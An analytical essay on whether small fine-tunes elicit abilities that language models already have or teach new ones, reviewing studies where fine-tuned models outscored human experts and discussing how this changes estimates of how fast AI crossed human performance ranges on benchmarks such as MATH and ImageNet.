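Readers objected that the post's original title, *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, was too strong. One pointed out that more training might have closed the gap, that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably used a very small LoRA adapter, and that GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge amount of chess in one particular notation. These are good reasons not to generalize about fine-tuning from one model, and they also suggest why fine-tuning might fail to bring out an ability the model already has.

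Later work got better chess out of chat models by changing the prompt. Willison (2024) describes experiments by the blogger Dynomight in which GPT-4o played almost as well as the text-continuing GPT-3.5. Giving GPT-4o three examples and having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one were the changes that helped most. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model using another notation, which records the positions of the pieces instead of the moves. It reached an Elo rating of 1788, roughly that of a good club player, though a rating after fine-tuning doesn't show how much chess the model knew beforehand.

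A failed fine-tune is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If a single demonstration restores a skill, the model almost certainly had it already, but if a thousand demonstrations do nothing, the skill may be missing or the layout, adapter or learning rate may be wrong. An evaluator can strengthen the case that the skill is missing by trying several layouts and running the same procedure on a similar model in which the skill is known to be hidden. If the fine-tune works on that model but not on the tested one, the tested model is more likely to lack the skill.

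## Small fine-tunes that passed human experts

The imaginary fine-tune that raised a model's score from 35 to 85, above both novices and experts, has several real counterparts. Since 2025, researchers have used small fine-tunes to make models outperform experts at forecasting the results of experiments, judging papers, imitating novelists and questioning patients. Whether the training created these skills depends on what each model could do beforehand, which is often unclear. Some of the experts were also very easy to beat.

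### Which research idea works better?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can predict how AI experiments turn out. Each question describes a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and asks which method did better on most of the benchmarks in the published results. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs of methods, with only the right answer as the target. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method came out after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's knowledge ends. The model also received summaries of related older papers.

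GPT-4.1's score rose from 51.9% to 77.0% after training. The standard error of each figure is about one point, so luck can't explain the gain. But some of it may have had little to do with judging research. Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted contradictory answers as wrong. Under this rule, random guessing would score 25% and always picking the first idea would score zero. If GPT-4.1 gave contradictory answers to 30% of the questions before training, it was right on 74% of the rest.

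A later experiment shows how large this effect can be. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same questions. Without fine-tuning or written-out reasoning, it scored 2.7%. Only a strong preference for one position could produce a score so far below 25%. After fine-tuning on the paper's own set of idea pairs, it scored 63.4%, but an unknown share of that gain came from learning to ignore the order.

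Training GPT-4.1 on its own reasoning did not help. Wen and colleagues had the model write several arguments for each training pair, discarded those that reached the wrong conclusion, and fine-tuned it on a selection of the rest. It scored about 48%. They suspect that a model that is guessing often reaches the right answer by a bad argument. If GPT-4.1 could already judge ideas to some extent, it apparently could not explain its judgements.

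### A difference of seven pairs

For the human baseline, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural-language processing, five for each of five topics. These experts judged 45 of the test pairs, spending an average of nine minutes on each. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%).

A difference of seven pairs could easily be luck. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

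√(0.644 × 0.356/45 + 0.489 × 0.511/45) ≈ 0.103

The gap of 15.6 points therefore has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points either way.

Because the system and the experts judged the same pairs, a better test uses only the pairs that one got right and the other got wrong. We can't tell from the overall scores how many such pairs there were. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect the system alone to be right on about 15 pairs and the experts alone on about 8. Flipping a fair coin once for each of those pairs would give a split at least that uneven 21% of the time. The gap would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the experts were right on at most one pair that the system got wrong.

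The best expert on each topic did better, and together these five people scored 60.0%, two pairs fewer than the system. But Wen and colleagues chose them by their scores on the same 45 pairs, so luck probably inflated the figure.

### Experts who do little better than guessing

The experts' 48.9% accuracy is about what random guessing would produce. With only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could be from about 34% to 64%, so they may have had some skill that the experiment was too small to detect. They also didn't agree with each other much. Each expert sided with the majority of their group of five 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if everyone guessed at random. Wen and colleagues compare the experts' level of agreement to that between conference reviewers.

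Novices would presumably also score about 50%, so there is almost no gap between novices and experts on this task, and a model that learns anything will outscore both. GPT-4.1 became moderately good at something that people apparently can't do in nine minutes. This result is useful, but quite different from overtaking people at a skill they have spent years acquiring.

The experts did somewhat better in Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. The task was to read a 120–150-word pitch for a management paper, with the results and the journal's name removed, and decide which of four journal tiers had published the paper. The test had 30 pitches from each tier, so guessing would score 25%. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 4,479 pitches labelled by tier took about an hour on one chip and raised its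 score from 26.7% to 59.2%.

Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members scored 36.2% individually. Their majority vote scored 41.6% on the 89 pitches where it wasn't tied. This comparison is stronger evidence than the one with 45 pairs. When Gong and colleagues combined two of their fine-tuned models, the combination was right and the majority vote wrong on 32 of the 89 pitches, while the reverse happened on 13. If the two were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

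The baseline is still weak. The typical editor spent under two minutes on each pitch, and each pitch had only about three ratings. Individually, 174 junior researchers scored 31.7%, within five points of the editors. The editors agreed moderately about which pitches were better but hardly at all about which tier each belonged in. They may be much better at comparing papers than this test suggests.

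### Ranking papers and naming their tier

The untuned models seem to have had the same difficulty as the editors. In March 2026, Gong and colleagues tested 11 leading models, which averaged 31.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the papers in a single tier, and six of the models never used the lowest tier. A model that puts every paper in one tier scores 25%, even if it could rank all 120 perfectly.

The results were very different when the researchers showed models two pitches at a time and asked which was better. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% without fine-tuning and 84.3% after training on the tier labels, where guessing would score 50%. About three quarters of the fine-tuned model's lead over guessing was therefore present before fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning elicited an ability GPT-4.1 already had, though a 4-billion-parameter model may have started with less of it.

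The fine-tune also seems to have taught the models something new. The researchers chose which journals belonged in which tier, so no model could have learned the exact boundaries before the fine-tune. Standards also change over time. A Qwen3 model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% and put about 50% too many papers in the top tier, while one trained on recent papers scored 58.3%.

The models may also have learned which topics each journal publishes. Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in seven other fields, and the best score, 85.5%, was in psychology. The lowest tier there included *Ecopsychology* and *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality*, so the topic alone could reveal the tier of some papers. Gong and colleagues reply that if such surface cues were enough, untuned models would not score close to chance, but untuned models had no examples linking topics to these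 tiers. In management, naming well-known journal rankings in the prompt did not close the gap, although a ranking doesn't show which topics each journal publishes.

### Models that were ahead before fine-tuning

In BrainBench, a test of neuroscience knowledge, models beat experts without any fine-tuning for the task. Each question shows two versions of a recent paper's abstract, one with its results changed, and the test-taker has to pick the original. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 81.4% for the models and 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about a question's subject scored 66.2%.

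The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the two texts and took the more probable one as its choice, instead of asking which version was right. This avoids problems with formats and instructions. Luo and colleagues warn that asking for an answer in words can give less reliable results than using the probabilities. Versions of the models tuned for chat did worse than the originals.

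Luo and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 1.3 billion tokens from two decades of neuroscience papers. This raised its BrainBench score by only three percentage points, or six of the 200 questions. They also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, and it also beat the human experts. Next-token prediction on scientific text can evidently create this ability without any examples of the test task. Wen and colleagues consider BrainBench much easier than predicting which of two ideas will work, so the result may not apply to their task.

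In *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines*, by Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), some models also outperformed clinicians before fine-tuning. A model asks a simulated patient five questions, and a second model makes a diagnosis from the answers. The diagnosis was right 74.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 asked the questions, 68.2% when clinicians asked them, and 58.5% when Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, asked them.

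The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 3,000 dialogues. All three scored below the clinicians before training and often scored above them afterward. The two smaller models matched or beat GPT-4.1 on some measures. Seo and colleagues suggest that once a model knows enough medicine, its score depends on whether it can use that knowledge to ask good questions. As evidence, they cite MedGemma-4B, which had extra medical training but still scored below the clinicians.

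This would make the fine-tune a case of elicitation. But language models wrote the dialogues and clinicians reviewed them, so Qwen may have been learning from better interviewers. The scoring may also have put the clinicians at a disadvantage. Each question came with a list of possible answers, and one of the measures gave credit for every relevant symptom on the list, whether or not the patient chose it. A longer list could earn more points, and a model can learn to write longer lists without getting better at medicine.

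### Imitating a novelist

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The writers and the models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, using 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what to write. The same 28 writers then judged pairs of passages without knowing which were AI-generated. No one judged their own work.

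With prompting alone, these expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, and the preference reversed:

| Expert readers' odds ratio for the AI passage | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| better written | 0.13 | 1.87 |

An odds ratio of 8.16 here corresponds to readers choosing the AI passage 74% of the time. It compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one, so it doesn't mean that readers chose the AI passage eight times as often. The equivalent figure for writing quality is 58%. Before fine-tuning, the two figures were about 29% and 27%, but they aren't fully comparable with the later ones because the prompted passages came from three different models and covered 50 authors.

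Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between the amount of text by an author and how much readers preferred the result. If GPT-4o had been learning each style from nothing, more text should have helped. But at the prices they give, even the cheapest fine-tune used nearly a million tokens, as much as several novels, so the model might have learned a great deal from the first few books and little from the rest.

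The changes in the prose are better evidence of elicitation. Software for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the clichés that had put off expert readers largely disappeared. GPT-4o had already been trained as a helpful assistant, which may have given it a bland manner that prompting couldn't remove. Its pretraining data probably included a lot of good fiction, possibly some of these authors' books. Fine-tuning the model on one author and then asking it for another's style would show how much of the improvement came from dropping the assistant's manner.

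The human writers set a high baseline for imitation, earning $75 for each short passage they wrote in another author's voice. GPT-4o beat these promising young writers at that task, but this doesn't show that it could beat the authors they were imitating.

### Changing the base model

The 29 solutions from DeepSeek's R1 helped a large Qwen model far more than the smaller ones, so they can't have contained the whole skill. Three of the studies above allow the same test, in which the fine-tune stays fixed and the base changes:

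| Fine-tuning data | Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 idea pairs (Wen and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | 45.0% | 53.7% |
| the same | GPT-4.1 | 51.9% | 77.0% |
| about 9,600 idea pairs (Mule and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 30.0% | 56.5% |
| the same | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 20.1% | 77.1% |
| 4,479 management pitches (Gong and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-nano | 25.0% | 57.5% |
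| the same | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 26.7% | 59.2% |
| the same | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 22.5% | 58.3% |

Fine-tuning on the 6,000 idea pairs improved GPT-4.1 by 25 points and GPT-3.5 by less than nine, so much of GPT-4.1's gain depended on something that GPT-3.5 lacked. A model's starting score may not reveal what that is, since Qwen3 began ten points below Llama and finished about twenty points above it.

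The better base may have started with more of the relevant knowledge rather than the skill itself. GPT-3.5's knowledge ends in September 2021, nearly three years before GPT-4.1's, so many of the methods in the questions were unfamiliar to it. Wen and colleagues think this partly explains GPT-3.5's small gain. Knowing the methods is only part of the skill, just as someone who has memorised every racehorse's record still has to learn which details predict a win.

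GPT-4.1 may also have been better at learning the task, like the Spanish speaker who picks up Italian quickly. It is a stronger model than GPT-3.5 in general, so we would expect it to learn more from 6,000 examples even if neither model could judge research ideas beforehand. Another possibility is that the training settings suited one model better.

Similar final scores are also hard to interpret. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the management pitches, including GPT-4.1, and all four scored between 55.0% and 59.2%. They conclude that the signal is in the data and not in any particular model. But with 120 pitches, each score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which could hide real differences. All four models may also have been close to the highest score possible from the pitch alone, because a paper's journal depends partly on how well the research was done, which the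 pitch leaves out. Equal latent skill in the base models would also produce similar scores. The scores varied more in sociology, where the test had 200 pitches and the three smaller models scored 51.0%, 54.0% and 65.5%.

Researchers could make the test more informative by choosing base models with the same knowledge cut-off and measuring how fast each one learns something certainly new, such as an invented set of rules. If two models learn the rules equally fast but one gains far more from the idea pairs, general learning ability probably doesn't explain the difference. A jump after the first few dozen examples would then suggest that the skill was latent.

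Mule and colleagues argued that this task does not need a leading model, since Qwen3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.1% on their test and untuned GPT-5 scored 61.1%. However, their test pairs came from public tables of benchmark results and were no newer than their training pairs, so Qwen3's pretraining data may have included some of the answers. On pairs from other fields with results published in 2024 or later, Qwen3 scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. Versions of Qwen3 scored higher, between 56% and 67%, on the test set from Wen and colleagues. But Wen and colleagues chose their cut-off date to suit GPT-4.1, and Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its pretraining data may have included some of those answers too.

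### Labels that no expert could supply

Someone had to run an experiment to find out which of two research methods worked better, because the result does not follow from the question as the answer to a mathematics problem does. Since experts can hardly predict these results, the labels in the 6,000 pairs seem clearly to be new information.

GPT-4.1 may already have seen many of these results in pretraining, because the training pairs came from papers published before its knowledge cut-off. The results don't answer the test questions, which involve later ideas, so whatever carried over from the training pairs must have been more general, such as which kinds of method tend to disappoint. GPT-4.1 could have picked this up from reading thousands of papers, in which case the labels only showed it what to report. Or it could have learned the pattern from the labels themselves.

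The number of bits is consistent with both possibilities. Suppose GPT-4.1 started with a loss of one bit per label and ended up 77% confident in each answer, whether right or wrong. Its average loss would fall to 0.78 bits, so its excess description length could be at most about 1,330 bits. At one bit per character, that is half a page of English. Explaining the task takes far less than that, but half a page of good advice about which ideas fail could also teach the model something it didn't know.

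A more direct test would replace the real outcomes with labels that are consistent according to the model, as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* did for other tasks. If GPT-4.1 still scored close to 77%, the pattern must have come from pretraining. If it scored well only with the real outcomes, the experiments behind them would have supplied something the model lacked or could not identify by itself. Until someone runs such a test, it seems wrong to call this fine-tune pure elicitation just because the data set was small.

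Using rewards instead of labels doesn't avoid the problem. Mule and colleagues also trained Qwen3 by reinforcement learning, which raised its score from 25.3% to 72.7% without any example answers. But with only two options, the reward reveals the label completely. The model's written reasoning became incoherent during this run while its score stayed high, so the model seems to have learned to predict winners without learning to argue for them.

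### Applying the earlier criteria

Judged by compute, all of these fine-tunes count as elicitation. Each management pitch is roughly 500 tokens with instructions, so two passes through 4,479 of them come to about 4.5 million tokens, less than 0.001% of a trillion-token pretraining run. Yet this fine-tune taught models how a group of researchers had divided up the journals. The neuroscience fine-tune used nearly 300 times as many tokens and achieved the smallest gain.

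Sampling is useless for the cases with two or four possible answers, because a model sampled repeatedly would get the right one by chance. It would be more useful for fiction, where readers could compare the best of 100 prompted passages with the human ones. If they liked that passage as much as the fine-tuned ones, GPT-4o could write that well before fine-tuning. The same approach would work for interviews with simulated patients.

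The management papers provide the clearest evidence of how far the gains spread. When Gong and colleagues tested the models fine-tuned on those papers in the other seven fields, they averaged between 32% and 38%, far below the scores of models trained on those fields. This would be expected if much of the gain came from learning about particular journals. For research ideas, Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

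The new-data criterion separates the cases better. GPT-4o's original training data probably included a good deal of literary fiction, and Qwen2.5's probably included enough medicine for it to generate sensible questions, so those two fine-tunes look mostly like elicitation. It is unclear, though, what Qwen2.5 learned from the models that wrote its dialogues. The management fine-tune brought out an existing ability to recognize better papers and added knowledge of the tiers. Whether the research-ideas fine-tune elicited or created a capability depends on whether GPT-4.1 had already learned from its original training data which kinds of idea succeed. We can't determine that from its low starting score or GPT-3.5's small gain.

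## How the classification changes measured crossing speeds

If a fine-tune only revealed what a base model could already do, the recorded dates when AI passed the human baselines are too late. The measured speed at which AI crossed the range between those baselines may therefore be too high or too low.

### ImageNet, where no skill was latent

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010, researchers competed each year to build programs that could name the object in a photograph within five guesses. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts had five people try the task without training and used their median accuracy of 81% as the low baseline. The high baseline was the 94.9% accuracy of an annotator who had learned many of the categories beforehand.

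The best program in 2010 got 28.2% wrong. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet got 15.3% wrong, beating the untrained people's 19%. Another network got 4.5% wrong in 2015, so AI crossed this range in three years.

Researchers had trained both networks for this task. There was no general base model that might already have had the skill, so the scores were a good guide to what AI could do at the time.

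The choice of baselines still affects the measured crossing speed. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses the same contests but treats a 5.1% error rate as average for people, about twice that rate as beginner level, and half that rate as superhuman. By these standards, the crossing took four years, from 2013 to 2017.

Each network also went from random guessing to its final accuracy in a single training run. AI Impacts doesn't count the length of that run as a crossing time, because it aims to measure how fast the best systems improve from one to the next.

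### From classification to speed

People test general models on many tasks that nobody trained them for, so a low score may not mean that the ability is missing. The argument that the classification matters goes like this:

1. A crossing should run from when AI first had the lower level of ability to when it first had the higher one.
2. The dates on record are those on which someone first demonstrated each level.
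3. If a fine-tune elicited the ability, the base model already had it, and the recorded date includes a delay in discovery.
4. If the fine-tune created the ability, there was no such delay.
5. So the recorded dates give the right speed only if we correct for the fine-tunes that were elicitation.

If d_low and d_high are the delays at the two baselines, then

true time = measured time + d_low − d_high

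Equal delays at the two baselines cancel out. Progress was slower than it looked if the delay was longer at the low baseline, and faster than it looked if the delay was longer at the high baseline.

The third premise is too simple for fine-tunes that both reveal and create capability. In the earlier example, where novices score 40 and experts 80, two days of fine-tuning raise a model from 35 to 85. If 30 of those 50 points came from elicitation, the base model's real level was 65. It had already passed the novices but not the experts, so only the date for passing novices needs correcting.

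When a fine-tune creates an ability, the jump in performance is real but may be limited to one narrow skill. Gong and colleagues' models learned to sort management papers into journal tiers better than editors did, but they did much worse in other fields. That result therefore doesn't establish when AI overtook editors in general.

When a single fine-tune takes a model from below novices to above experts, neither classification gives a usable crossing speed. If the fine-tune elicited the capability, the base model was already above the experts, and the result doesn't show when AI passed the novices. If it created the capability, the two days it took are the length of a training run, which isn't how anyone measures the crossing time for ImageNet.

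To measure crossing speed, researchers could apply the same fine-tune to a series of older base models and find the first to pass each baseline. Wen and colleagues trained two models on their 6,000 pairs of research ideas, but two are too few to show a reliable trend. Their experts also did about as well as guessing, so there is hardly any gap between chance and expert performance for a model to cross.

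### MATH from 40% to 90%

The competition problems in MATH have a low baseline of 40%, from a doctoral student, and a high one of 90%, from an olympiad medallist. How long AI took to get from one to the other depends on which systems count:

| What counts | Passed 40% | Passed 90% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| every system | Minerva, June 2022 | o1, September 2024 | 26 months |
| general models, including o1 | GPT-4, March 2023 | o1, September 2024 | 18 months |
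| general models without training to reason | GPT-4, March 2023 | probably not by December 2024 | over 21 months |
| base models, if only Minerva's training was elicitation | PaLM, April 2022 | o1, September 2024 | 29 months |
| base models, if only o1's training was elicitation | Minerva, June 2022 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 22 months |
| base models, if both were elicitation | PaLM, April 2022 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 25 months |

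The first count runs from Minerva's 50.3% to o1, a model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports a score of 94.8% for o1 with one answer per problem. According to *HARP* (2024), that score is for MATH-500, but these 500 problems are a random sample of the test, and the standard error is only about one point. A specialised system that picked the best of many answers could have passed 90% before o1, which would shorten the first count.

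For the second count, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), who studied having GPT-4 check its mathematics by running code, give the plain model a score of 42.2%. GPT-4 is an imperfect example of a general model, because OpenAI mixed some of MATH's training problems into its pretraining data. Whether o1 belongs in this count is also debatable, and progress looks slower without it. *Gemini* (2023) reports 53.2% for Google's largest model in December 2023, and a year later *HARP* listed Gemini 1.5 Pro at 86.5%.

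The eight-month gap between the first two counts has as much to do with voting as with specialised training. The students who set the baselines gave one answer each. Minerva scored only 33.6% with one answer, so if only single answers counted, both crossings would start with GPT-4.

The low baseline is also imprecise. If the doctoral student's true level were one standard error higher, at 51%, Minerva would have scored just below it even with voting.

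### Dating the base model

The last three rows of the table use a fine-tuned model's score as evidence about its base model. Minerva's base was PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022. OpenAI's post doesn't name o1's base, so those rows are based on the assumption that it was GPT-4o or a model of about the same age.

The 22-month row fits the earlier evidence best of the three. Minerva's training added a great deal of new mathematical text, while reinforcement learning seems mostly to increase how often the model gives answers that the base model could already reach.

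But dating o1's ability to GPT-4o assumes that no older model could have reached 90% with the same training. OpenAI had a working version of GPT-4 by December 2022. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base GPT-4 on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material and had it write 1,860 solutions to each problem. A second model then picked the best solution to each, and its picks were correct for 78.2% of the problems.

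That figure overstates what GPT-4 could do alone, because the second model had learned from 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. It could also understate what better training would have brought out in GPT-4. If training like o1's would have taken GPT-4 past 90%, AI reached the medallist's level by December 2022, less than six months after Minerva surpassed the student. The estimates would then range from 6 to 29 months, nearly a fivefold difference.

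The true crossing time could fall outside even that range, because each date shows only that some model had the ability by then, and possibly earlier. The crossing would be longer than measured if it started earlier, and shorter if only its end came earlier.

### The forecasts that Minerva overtook

In August 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best MATH score over the next four years. The record at the time was 6.9%. They predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and just over 50% for 2025, and Steinhardt thought the second figure surprisingly high. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the day the first forecast came due. A separate group of forecasters had considered a score that high fairly unlikely even by 2026.

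Part of this error came from a delay in discovery unrelated to fine-tuning. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, which OpenAI had already made public, and it scored 19.1%. AI had therefore passed the forecast of 12.7% before Minerva came out, but the published record was still 6.9%.

The explanation for the rest of the forecasters' error depends on how we classify Minerva's training. If the training elicited an ability PaLM already had, the forecasters were wrong about what PaLM could do. If it created the ability, they failed to foresee that someone would train a large model on that much mathematics.

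The next year's forecasts were more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the June 2023 record on MATH as 69.6%, close to the middle of Steinhardt's own forecast. Lightman and colleagues' model reached that score with ordinary voting. The 78.2% score didn't count because the model that picked the solutions had trained on some of MATH's test problems.

Steinhardt attributes about 8 points of that year's gain to a step in which the model trained on its own correct solutions. Lightman and colleagues say this step was "not intended to teach the generator new skills", only to make it set out its solutions line by line. If Steinhardt is right, a large part of the year's progress probably came from elicitation.

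MATH accuracy then exceeded the 2021 forecast for 2025 as well. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025.

### Specialists and general models on one curve

Suppose specialised systems pass novices in 2020 and experts in 2024, while general models pass novices in 2023 and experts in 2027. Each type of system takes four years to get from novice to expert level. But a chart that combines the general models' date for passing novices with the specialised systems' date for passing experts shows a crossing of one year, and the opposite combination shows seven.

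If a chart always uses the first system of any type to pass each baseline, its crossing time can't be shorter than the faster group's or longer than the slower group's. But if the two dates come from different groups, the crossing time describes neither group's progress.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a real example. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two of its systems together had solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. A year later, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level, and the announcement quoted by Willison describes it as a general reasoning model, "not an IMO-specific model". AI went from silver to gold in a year, but this doesn't show how long general models took.

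Sometimes the distinction makes little difference. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o did better than 11% of human competitors and o1 better than 89%. A version of o1 with further training on programming did better than 93%, so including it would hardly change the curve.

### People and models on a common scale

In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put groups of people on the same scale as AI models. It used a method from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The Lab entered each group of people as if it were another model:

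| Group | Estimated ability | When AI passed it |
|---|---|---|
| average people | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| skilled generalists | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| committees of domain experts | 2.97 | not yet, by the Lab's estimate |
| top performers | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 |

On this scale, AI took roughly three years to go from the level of average people to that of domain experts. The Lab bases its trend on the three strongest models at each date and doesn't separate gains in pretraining from gains in fine-tuning. Developers gave the models of 2025 far more reinforcement learning than those of 2022. If that training mostly elicited abilities the models already had, some older base models were more capable than their place on the scale suggests.

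Most of the human groups have only two to four scores. On MATH, the skilled generalists are represented by one doctoral student and the top performers by one medallist. The Lab also compares these two people's scores on problems of every level with models' scores on only the hardest level, which probably overstates how well the people did relative to the models.

The results also depend on which benchmarks the Lab includes. It dropped 8 of 38, mostly tests of common sense, because including them ranked average people above domain experts. Average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, while the experts had taken difficult science exams. Dropping those tests is reasonable for measuring technical skill, but it means the dates apply only to technical skill. When a reader objected that average people and experts still have jobs, the Lab replied that its claims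 are about benchmarks, not whether AI can replace anyone at work.

The Lab's data on the strongest AI models is already out of date. The strongest model in its database was GPT-5, at 2.81, just below the committees of experts. One of the committee scores is 35% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a best AI score of 40.7% at the end of 2025.

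By May 2026, it was hard to write a test on which experts would still beat AI. In a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, Greg Burnham argued that new benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four features: a text-only format, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts doing better than AI. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By mid-year, after AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, it was no longer clear that this prediction would hold. October 2027 therefore looks too late a date for AI to pass top performers, at least in mathematics.

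### Does only deployed performance matter?

Someone could reject the argument's first premise and say that only what deployed systems do matters, because a skill that nobody has brought out of a model has no effect on employers or customers. The right dates would then be when a system that people could use passed each baseline, however its developers had trained it.

This is a sensible way to study how AI has affected work so far. But it doesn't avoid the question of elicitation, because a deployed model's performance depends on how people use it. Zhou and colleagues list these MATH scores for versions of GPT-4, all from within about five months of its release:

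| How GPT-4 was used | Score |
|---|---|
| plain question | 42.2% |
| reasoning step by step | 50.4% |
| hints in the prompt | 53.9% |
| Code Interpreter, a version that writes and runs programs | 69.7% |
| the same, with a request to check the answer by program | 73.5% |
| the same, with a weighted vote among 16 answers | 84.3% |

Any user could have typed the one-sentence request to check the answer. Someone who wants to say what deployed systems could do in 2023 has to choose a row, which means deciding how much elicitation to allow. In the last three rows, the model also had a computer, while the people who set the baselines calculated by hand.

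Deployed performance is an even worse guide to how soon AI will cross the next range. A better prompt or a small fine-tune could take a model with a latent ability past the experts within days, while a model without it would need new data or much more training.
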